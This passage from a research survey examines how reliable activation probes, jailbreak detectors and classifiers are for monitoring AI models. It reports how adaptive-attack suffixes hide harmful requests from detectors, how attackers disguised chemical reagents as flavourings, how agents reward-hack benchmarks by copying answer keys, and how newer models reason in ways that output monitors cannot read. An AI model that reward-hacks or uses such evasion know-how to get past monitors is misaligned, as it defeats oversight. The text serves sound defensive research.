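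Averaging over tokens helps when an input has a few typos, because it dilutes their effect just as it dilutes a short harmful passage. It stops helping when typos are everywhere. A small neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe, so which tokens the classifier read mattered more than how complex it was.

A typo test can show that a probe relies on a surface cue only if the typos leave the meaning intact. To check this, David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare three models' responses to clean and mistyped prompts. Claude judged that the model had understood both versions as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. It judged the responses equivalent in only 76.6% of pairs, and in as few as half for one group of prompts with a typo in every second word. Heavy typos therefore affect the models' behaviour as well as the probe, which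 weakens the case that only the probe is fragile. The case is stronger for prompts with a few typos near the end, where 82% to 96% of responses were equivalent.

The researchers don't claim that their mix of typing errors matches what users type. The loss in a product would depend on how often errors fall in the last few words of a message. The loss is fairly easy to reduce. Retraining the probe on mistyped messages reduced it from 12.0 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and reading the probe at the end of that text reduced it to 0.6.

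### Harmful intent or the style of a dataset

The same probes did much worse on datasets they had never seen. Of the 29 datasets, 22 contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well in training by recognising a dataset's style. To remove that advantage, David and colleagues trained each probe on 28 datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every dataset. For the seven datasets with both kinds of prompt, the average AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design. The last-token probe's TPR at an FPR of 1% fell from 97.4% to 38.9%, a far larger drop than typing errors caused.

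At the standard threshold, every probe design flagged at least 97% of APIGen-MT, a collection of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools. On another harmless tool-use collection, the last-token probe flagged 93% of the prompts, while the attention probe flagged 0.5%. The scores also shifted between datasets, as in the earlier example of a probe that ranks prompts perfectly within each language but not across languages. For the probe that takes a plain average over the whole message, the AUROC was 0.84 when computed within each dataset and 0.75 when computed on the pooled scores.

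Testing a probe on a dataset left out of its training can show that it relied on something specific to its training data, but not what that was. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) edited prompts to find out what probes relied on. They trained probes to separate harmful questions from general instructions, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A classifier that counted words and short phrases, with no access to a language model, was usually more than 95% accurate, so high accuracy on these datasets does not require understanding harm.

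The team then had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts in different sentence forms, the probes flagged at most 17%. They also flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

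These edits are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary, but the activations may still contain information about harm. Hardly any harmless training example had the same form as the harmful ones, so the probes could learn to separate the two groups without using that information. Google's team included harmless security questions in training, and its probe flagged few such questions in the test.

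The same study reports that some probes caught fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. Both collections contain only harmful requests, so this figure is the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed threshold. A new threshold might have recovered part of the loss.

### Lies and deception

To collect lies for training a deception probe, researchers usually have to tell the model to lie, so the honest and dishonest examples differ in their instructions as well as their honesty. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography detected its lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0, and every other combination of the three subjects gave the same score. But all the prompts for lies used the same fiction-game template, and all the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe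 may have learned the template. Testing on new subjects couldn't reveal this, because the template stayed the same.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built some of the best-known deception probes in 2025. They trained one on true statements, each preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt these and other probes and tested them on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The dataset has 8,916 answers from three models. For each question, the model gave a true answer as a helpful assistant and a false one in character.

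In the original dataset, the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) is enough to tell true answers from false ones, because only the false ones follow a prompt that sets up the character. As a control, the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt. They also built tests in which the true answer is the one with some other suspicious trait. In one, a model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it. An AUROC near 0 on this test means the probe tracks obedience rather than truth. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

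| What the probe was trained on | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Plain facts, plus cases where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

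The probe trained on honesty instructions fell below chance once the system prompt no longer revealed the answer. The probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt performed about as well as before, as expected, because its training data already lacked that cue. But it did worst of all on the obedience test, so passing one control is no evidence that a probe will pass another.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because its training data included examples in which obedience and truth conflict. Its 0.98 with a shared system prompt is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters. The researchers still expect other cues to remain. On a Gemma model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on every test for a specific cue but only 0.17 with a shared system prompt, and they could not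 explain why.

A model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a default assistant, on the grounds that a false claim can mislead a user whatever the reason for it. If lying instead requires intent to deceive, a probe that doesn't flag role-play might be right, and the drop between the first two columns would partly reflect a disagreement about labels. This objection applies less to the obedience test, where a character's beliefs can't explain the low scores. The control also has a weakness, because the researchers inserted true answers into conversations where the model would have given false ones, so the probes had to score text that the model was unlikely to write.

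Other evidence suggests that prompt wording matters a great deal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variance in their performance to system prompt design, more than to the training data, the layer or the way of combining tokens. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger gain is an upper limit because the test results were used to choose the probes. An operator who doesn't know in advance what kind of deception to expect might gain much less.

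When a deception probe fails on a new dataset, the activations there may contain no usable signal. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) controls for this by training a second probe on the new dataset itself and using its performance as a ceiling. If the second probe does well, the signal exists and the original probe learned something else. If the second probe also does badly, better training data from elsewhere are unlikely to help a probe of that type.

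### Conversations with high stakes

Some probes have transferred well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations whose text suggests that significant harm could follow. They trained only on synthetic conversations and tested on real medical, chatbot and tool-use data. The workshop version of the paper reports a mean AUROC above 0.91 on this unfamiliar data, comparable to medium-sized language models set up as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. One of the probe designs, which takes the maximum over rolling averages, was a starting point for Google's rolling-window probe.

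Moving from synthetic to real text is a useful control, because a probe that had learned the mannerisms of the model that wrote the training conversations would find few of them in real ones. It is harder to rule out that the probe responds to subject matter, because medical vocabulary and high stakes often occur together in both kinds of text. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug for a patient and a student who asks for the same figure for a quiz use nearly the same words, but only the nurse's question is high-stakes. Testing the probe on pairs like this would show whether it responds to the stakes or to the topic. Training a word-counting classifier on the same synthetic conversations would show how well vocabulary alone predicts the stakes.

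A mean AUROC also doesn't show how well a probe works on inputs like an operator's own, which is what the operator most needs to know. AUROCs of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.76 on three datasets average 0.91, but a product whose traffic resembled the third dataset would get a much weaker detector than that average suggests.

*Legible Failures* (2026) reports successful transfer for a narrower property. Its probe detects when a model mismatches items in the prompt, for example by assigning one person's obligation to another. Across six models, a frozen probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the test used new vocabulary, new filler text or a new amount of interfering material, with a mean advantage of 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.14). When two of these changes were combined, the probe kept its advantage on five of the six models. The researchers could check each answer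 against the prompt, so the labels didn't depend on opinions about what counts as harmful or dishonest. However, the prompts were artificial and much more uniform than a product's traffic.

### Probes built on SAE features

A probe can read the strengths of SAE features instead of the raw activation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that limiting such a probe to a few features mostly did not help it handle unfamiliar inputs. It might have helped because, if features correspond to concepts, the probe should have less opportunity to pick up accidental cues.

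The formula for an SAE helps to explain why an advantage was never guaranteed. With f for the features' strengths and d for their directions, as before, the score of a plain linear probe is approximately

w·x ≈ constant + f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + f₃(w·d₃) + …

An SAE probe that uses every feature can therefore approximate any plain linear probe, including the cues that probe relies on, but it can't use information the SAE fails to reconstruct. Restricting the probe to a few features reduces its reliance on cues only if the remaining features aren't cues themselves. For example, a probe built on the "bomb" feature from Kissane and colleagues' general SAE would probably flag a history student's question about wartime bombing.

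A fair comparison requires training both kinds of probe on the same examples, setting both thresholds to the same false positive rate, and running both on the same unfamiliar datasets and harmless rewrites. SAE probes have one practical advantage, which is that researchers can read a random sample of the texts that activate each chosen feature and may notice a surface cue before running the probe on new data.

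Another way to re-describe activations has also given mixed results. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that describe each activation by its similarity to the activations of a fixed set of reference inputs. When trained on one collection of maths problems and tested on another, these probes had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for standard probes on the same model. Between two collections of safety-related conversations, they performed about the same as standard probes, with an average AUROC of 0.779 compared with 0.783.

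## False alarms and missed cases on real user traffic

Outsiders can rarely measure a detector's false-alarm rate in someone else's product because they can't see what its users type. The best public substitutes are collections of prompts that people sent to other chatbots. Tehabsim and colleagues used two of these, ToxicChat and WildChat, to test whether detectors stay within a set false-alarm limit when their thresholds were chosen on cleaner text. A few companies have also published figures from their own live traffic.

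### Thresholds set on curated prompts

The tidier text was Dolly, a collection of instructions that the software company Databricks released in 2023 for training chat models. The researchers tested four jailbreak detectors that read a model's internals:

- A linear probe classifies activations directly.
- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients, which show how the prompt would change the model's weights in training, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
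- HiddenDetect looks in the activations for signs of refusal.
- MTK (manifold trajectory kinetics) compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts.

The baseline detector reads only the text and measures its perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability.

For each detector on each of four chat models, the team set the threshold to flag 5% of 200 Dolly prompts. They then ran the detector on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat. The table gives the false positive rate (FPR) on the ToxicChat prompts.

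| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity (text only) | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On new Dolly prompts, MTK's false-alarm rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, so the threshold worked for the kind of text it came from. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% budget. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6%.

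The small number of Dolly prompts doesn't explain the gap. With a threshold based on 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the realised rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher. MTK also raised fewer false alarms when the researchers set its threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat. Hidden attacks in the user data don't explain the gap either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little.

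The main cause is that Dolly prompts receive lower scores than the prompts users type, so a threshold set on Dolly is too low for user traffic. For MTK and the probe, this is partly because both also use other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. But the perplexity detector uses no such examples, and it still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

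### Thresholds set on user prompts

When the researchers set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, MTK's realised FPR on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%. The stricter thresholds also caught fewer attacks. Averaged over twelve jailbreak families, the linear probe's TPR fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Testing these probes only with Dolly as the harmless text would have underestimated their false alarms and overestimated how many attacks they could catch within the budget.

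A detector can miss almost every prompt in some attack families without the averages showing it. One such family, SAA (simple adaptive attacks), wraps a harmful request in a fixed template and appends a string of characters. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but caught only 11.4% of the prompts at a realised FPR of 5.4%. A slightly lower threshold raised the FPR to 7.6% and caught all of them. Most SAA prompts therefore scored just below the original threshold, so the 11.4% depends heavily on which harmless prompts were used to set it. On Llama-3, MTK missed 99.8% of SAA prompts despite an AUROC of 0.918, and this result was much less sensitive to the exact threshold.

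The published SAA prompts all contain the same request, so the team also combined the template and suffixes with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix hides requests that MTK can otherwise detect. The suffixes came from the published prompts and may be less effective at jailbreaking the models on the new requests. The study counts attack prompts whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer.

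Results were much worse when false alarms were limited to 1%, which is closer to what a consumer product could tolerate. The table shows averages over the twelve families for Llama-3.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% budget | TPR at 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Perplexity (text only) | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
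| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The probe caught 41.6% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best result for any internal detector on any of the four models. MTK had the highest AUROC but caught less than half as many attacks as the probe, and barely more than the perplexity detector. On Llama-2, MTK caught 12.5% and the perplexity detector caught 17.1%. The perplexity detector caught every SAA prompt, because the suffix is improbable text, but missed most attacks written in fluent language.

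The figures at a target false positive rate of 1% are rough because 1% of 500 test prompts is five prompts. The actual rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The averages also give a family with 19 prompts the same weight as one with 500.

### How reference prompts change what a detector catches

At each layer, MTK sorts its reference prompts by their distance from the new prompt and computes the average position of the k nearest harmless ones. This average is

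r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)/k

where mⱼ is the number of malicious reference prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. If the six nearest references are harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless, the three harmless ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, so r is 3.33. MTK flags a prompt when its values across the layers are unusual for a harmless prompt. Changing the references therefore changes the scores even though the model and the prompt stay the same.

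Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts from the original source. They reset the threshold to a 5% budget each time. Each cell in the table shows the TPR for SAA, then the average TPR for the other eleven families, both averaged over three reference sets.

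| References | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

On three of the models, MTK went from missing nearly all SAA prompts to catching most or all of them. The ordinary replacements had no such effect, so the improvement came from the kind of prompt, not from the replacement itself. But on Llama-3 and Vicuna, detection of the other families was six to seven points lower than with the ordinary replacements. On Mistral, detection of the other families collapsed, and SAA detection did not improve. An operator who adds examples of a newly discovered attack to MTK's references therefore has to measure detection of every other family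 again.

The random choice of references also affects results. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and redrew only the references, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, though part of the variation between draws may be sampling error. MTK's developers had published one random seed per model. By average AUROC, those seeds ranked first of 50 on three models and second on the fourth, so a typical draw would have looked worse than the published ones. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why the published seeds ranked so high.

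All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models leading products use. The attackers used published prompts and did not adapt to the detectors, and an automatic system labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless. The researchers also had to adapt HiddenDetect, and they had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama-2, so those results may not represent the original methods. The exact rates may therefore not apply to current products. The failure of the Dolly thresholds is more likely to carry over, because it also occurred with the perplexity detector, which does not use activations.

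### What Google and Anthropic disclose

Kramár and colleagues state that their findings "directly informed" Google's deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Their published error rates come from the test sets described earlier, which include user traffic that the team treated as harmless. They don't report the alarm rate in the live products, the threshold in use, or which probe design Google chose. The deployment shows that Google considered the probes good enough to use, but outsiders can't check how well they work in those products.

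Anthropic has published more. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads Claude's activations during every exchange. When its score exceeds a threshold, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, trained as a classifier, reads the exchange as well. The final score is a weighted average:

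final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on production traffic in a shadow deployment, scoring live inputs without acting on the scores. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of all traffic. A probe deciding alone might do much worse.

A flag rate can be measured without labels, but it includes correct alarms as well as false ones. With a base rate of π, the FPR is therefore at most 0.05% / (1 − π), which is almost exactly 0.05% when harmful queries are rare. This is a strong result for false alarms, since it is far below the 1% limit at which the detectors in the academic study failed. But the flag rate gives almost no information about missed cases. If 0.01% of queries are harmful, a system with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.041% has a flag rate of 0.05%,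 and so does one with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.049%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flags were correct.

To look for missed cases, the researchers paid people to find jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. Language models graded the answers. The table compares four systems and shows how much computing each one uses relative to the first.

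| System | Relative cost | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

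The probe system's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute. Two systems without a probe refused less traffic. The probe system had the lowest rate of successful attacks, at 0.005 per thousand queries, but that rate is based on only one successful attack. If the attempts were independent, a 95% interval would be about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rates of all three other systems. The team also changed the questions and the rewards during the programme, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

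The paper compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first such system. That comparison overstates the improvement because the 0.38% represents 19 extra refusals across 5,000 random Claude.ai user conversations, and a conversation can contain many queries. In the table, the older design with separate classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

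The figures also include a small test of whether thresholds chosen on one set of user prompts carry over to another company's traffic. Anthropic set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and on its own traffic they stayed under that rate, refusing 0.073% and 0.038%. But both systems take text as input, not activations, and because they refused so much less than 0.1%, they may have missed attacks they could have caught.

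A probe's false-positive rate can also be higher on some kinds of harmless requests than it is overall. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe caught nearly as many attacks as a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A product for chemists or biologists could therefore have a considerably higher false-positive rate than Claude's general traffic.

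### Personal information in messages to Rakuten

Evaluators can count missed cases on real messages for some targets, such as phone numbers, because people can find them by reading the messages. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one such test. Goodfire worked with the Japanese technology group Rakuten to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents.

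The detectors read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one answering the user. The team trained them only on messages written by a language model, to avoid training on customers' personal data, and Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data during development. The team tested the detectors on three sets of messages: synthetic ones like those in training, a mix that included synthetic messages closer in format to real ones, and real production messages. The main measure was recall, or TPR, the share of items of personal information that a detector finds.

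Probes built on SAE features kept their recall on real messages better than attention probes or probes on raw activations. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, found that its SAE probes mostly did not generalise better. Goodfire suggests that one reason may be a larger shift from synthetic to real messages than the shifts in earlier studies, and that the Japanese text, the smaller SAE dictionary or the scoring of individual tokens may also have contributed. In English-only tests on synthetic data, the SAE probes had no advantage.

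A conventional text classifier, much smaller than Llama and trained on the same task, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat them when finding half of an item was enough. The result is good evidence that SAE features can help a probe transfer to real data, but weaker evidence that Rakuten needed a probe at all. Goodfire argues that once the small model is running, a company can add more probes at almost no cost.

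Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, doesn't say how many production messages the test used or who marked the personal information in them. It claims in its research report that the probes cost 10 to 500 times less than language-model judges of similar accuracy, but gives a range of 15 to 500 in its product account. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes after the test, so the test doesn't measure how they have performed since.

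### Reward hacking in benchmark runs

Goodfire's more recent monitors target something less visible, reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success for a task without doing the task as intended, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, did this in 50% to 96% of their runs on three benchmarks for AI agents. The company found a direction in activation space by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. It says that probes for reward hacking catch cases missed by monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

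These runs are on benchmark tasks, not user traffic. If reward hacking is much rarer in a company's product, a larger share of the probes' alarms there will be false. The base rate also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Goodfire counts behaviour such as reasoning about hidden tests or reproducing a memorised solution, so an operator who cares only about sabotaged graders would have far fewer cases to detect.

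Goodfire shows the internet texts that activate the direction most as evidence that it represents cheating. One is a passage about computers designed to be fast only in speed tests. The probes' results on new tasks are better evidence, because top examples can make a direction look more specific than it is, as they did for the random directions in BERT.

### Why missed cases are harder to measure

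An operator can estimate how often a detector raises false alarms by reading the conversations it flags. Suppose a product has a million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and a detector flags 500, including 80 of the harmful ones. Reading all 500 would show that 16% of the alarms were correct and that the false positive rate was about 0.04%.

The 20 missed conversations are among the 999,500 that nobody has read. A random sample of 10,000 of these would probably contain none of them, and by the 3/n rule there could still be as many as 300 missed conversations. The operator would know only that the TPR was at least 80/380, or 21%. Reviewers would have to read about half a million conversations to expect to find ten missed cases.

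Reviewers' mistakes make this worse. If they wrongly call one harmless conversation in a thousand harmful, they will report about ten missed cases in a sample of 10,000 where the true number is probably zero. They can also overlook real cases, because attackers disguise their requests. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had a model refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which makes the answer look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the instructions.

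Missed cases are also harder to find because an attacker who gets through has good reason to keep quiet, whereas a harmless user whose request is blocked may complain. Companies rely heavily on bounties because paying attackers to report their successes reverses that incentive. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with its bounty programmes for jailbreaking its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all the bounty participants, and Anthropic says it met that goal in October.

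Searches by paid attackers show which attacks work, but not what share of real misuse a detector misses. That share depends on which attacks real users try and how often, and paid attackers may be more skilled or persistent than most real users. The rate of 0.005 per thousand queries is how often paid attackers discovered working jailbreaks, so subtracting it from 1 does not give the detector's true positive rate.

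Missed cases are even harder to measure when the target is something a model doesn't write down. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from trying to understand models' mechanisms fully towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of the team's priorities is monitoring for misaligned behaviour that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

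Lindsey says that monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This strengthens the case for probes but also removes a source of labels for testing them. If a model's bad intentions appear only in its activations, a reviewer who reads the transcript can't tell whether a probe was right not to flag it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of AI monitoring in general that many techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

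Independent measurements may become available for some of these systems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, on 16 November 2026, and the agreements can give the assessors access to its monitoring systems. The first assessments concern models in training and internal use, so they won't measure how often a detector misses harmful requests from customers.

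## Measuring what inputs a deployed model receives

To choose test inputs that resemble a product's traffic, evaluators need a description of that traffic. The main sources are the public chatbot logs used in several of the studies above and the statistics developers publish about their own products. The two cover different people and uses, and neither covers all of them.

### Public conversation logs

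LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, collected through a demo of the Vicuna model and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* reports that the dataset covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models, and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. The 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average only 1.9 user messages each, so they provide little material for testing a tool on long exchanges.

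For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. They collected a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, along with each user's country, state and hashed IP address. People who already paid for ChatGPT had little use for the free access, and the sharing requirement gave people with confidential work a good reason to decline.

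A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but it needs more cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and uses only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity. One filtering step removed 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, more than 200 each. The remaining addresses averaged 1.4. Without such filtering, a few automated users can dominate a random sample.

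The third collection, ToxicChat, was the main stand-in for user traffic in the jailbreak-detector study by Tehabsim and colleagues. It consists of about 10,000 prompts to the Vicuna demo, which also supplied part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. A threshold that works on both collections has therefore been tested on overlapping groups of users.

The collections also differ in subject. Many WildChat users asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for exploring both collections, also finds a distinct group of chemistry conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A probe for chemical-weapons requests might raise more false alarms there than on an ordinary assistant's traffic.

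### What developers report about their own traffic

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published several studies of their own traffic. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations and applies it to Claude.ai. Anthropic then used the tool for its Economic Index, a study of AI at work covered in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) automatically classifies a random sample of messages, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) uses ChatGPT conversations to build safety tests.

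| Study | Sample | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations on the Free and Pro plans | Business customers and software that calls Claude directly (API traffic) |
| Economic Index | About 1 million Claude conversations from seven days, before filtering | Conversations unrelated to work |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, May 2024 to June 2025 | Everything outside the consumer plans |
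| Anthropic's Claude Code analysis | About 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, October 2025 to April 2026 | Non-interactive sessions |
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, August 2025 to March 2026 | Enterprise, API, employee and coding-agent traffic, temporary chats, file attachments, and users who don't share their data |

Even two general assistants can have different traffic. On Claude.ai, web and mobile app development alone made up over 10% of conversations. On ChatGPT, practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80%, and programming was a relatively small share. A false-positive rate measured mostly on code would therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on ChatGPT's consumer traffic.

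The gaps matter because business and API traffic probably includes many of the long documents and automated tasks that are hardest for probes. Agent inputs differ even more from chatbot inputs. According to Williams and colleagues, a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, so files and tool outputs may make up far more of the model's input than the user's messages.

### How Clio summarises conversations

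Clio lets analysts study conversations without reading them. It works in six steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wants, leaving out private details. Ordinary code records simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. Another model turns each summary into a vector, and an algorithm called k-means groups summaries whose vectors are close together.
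3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals private information.
6. Claude arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics to thousands of narrow ones.

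Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

Reviewers checked the summaries against 200 conversations and found 96% accurate. Most errors occurred in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. For example, the developer's session described earlier included a failed upload, a function name and a German apology, but it could easily be categorized only as "debugging".

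In a larger test, Clio sorted 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages into 20 topics with 94% accuracy. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects. Claude had written each chat to fit one of the topics, and the researchers gave Clio the list. Finding unknown topics in real conversations is harder, so Clio is probably less accurate at it.

An automated check found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the final descriptions. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that layers of such checks don't formally guarantee privacy.

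Clio can also show where a detector fails. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. This method can't find errors that Claude and the classifiers share. It also can't find a single case of extreme misuse, because Clio reports only patterns that occur in many conversations.

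The questions given to Clio can give misleading results on new inputs. In spring 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR run their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which is less casual and less creative.

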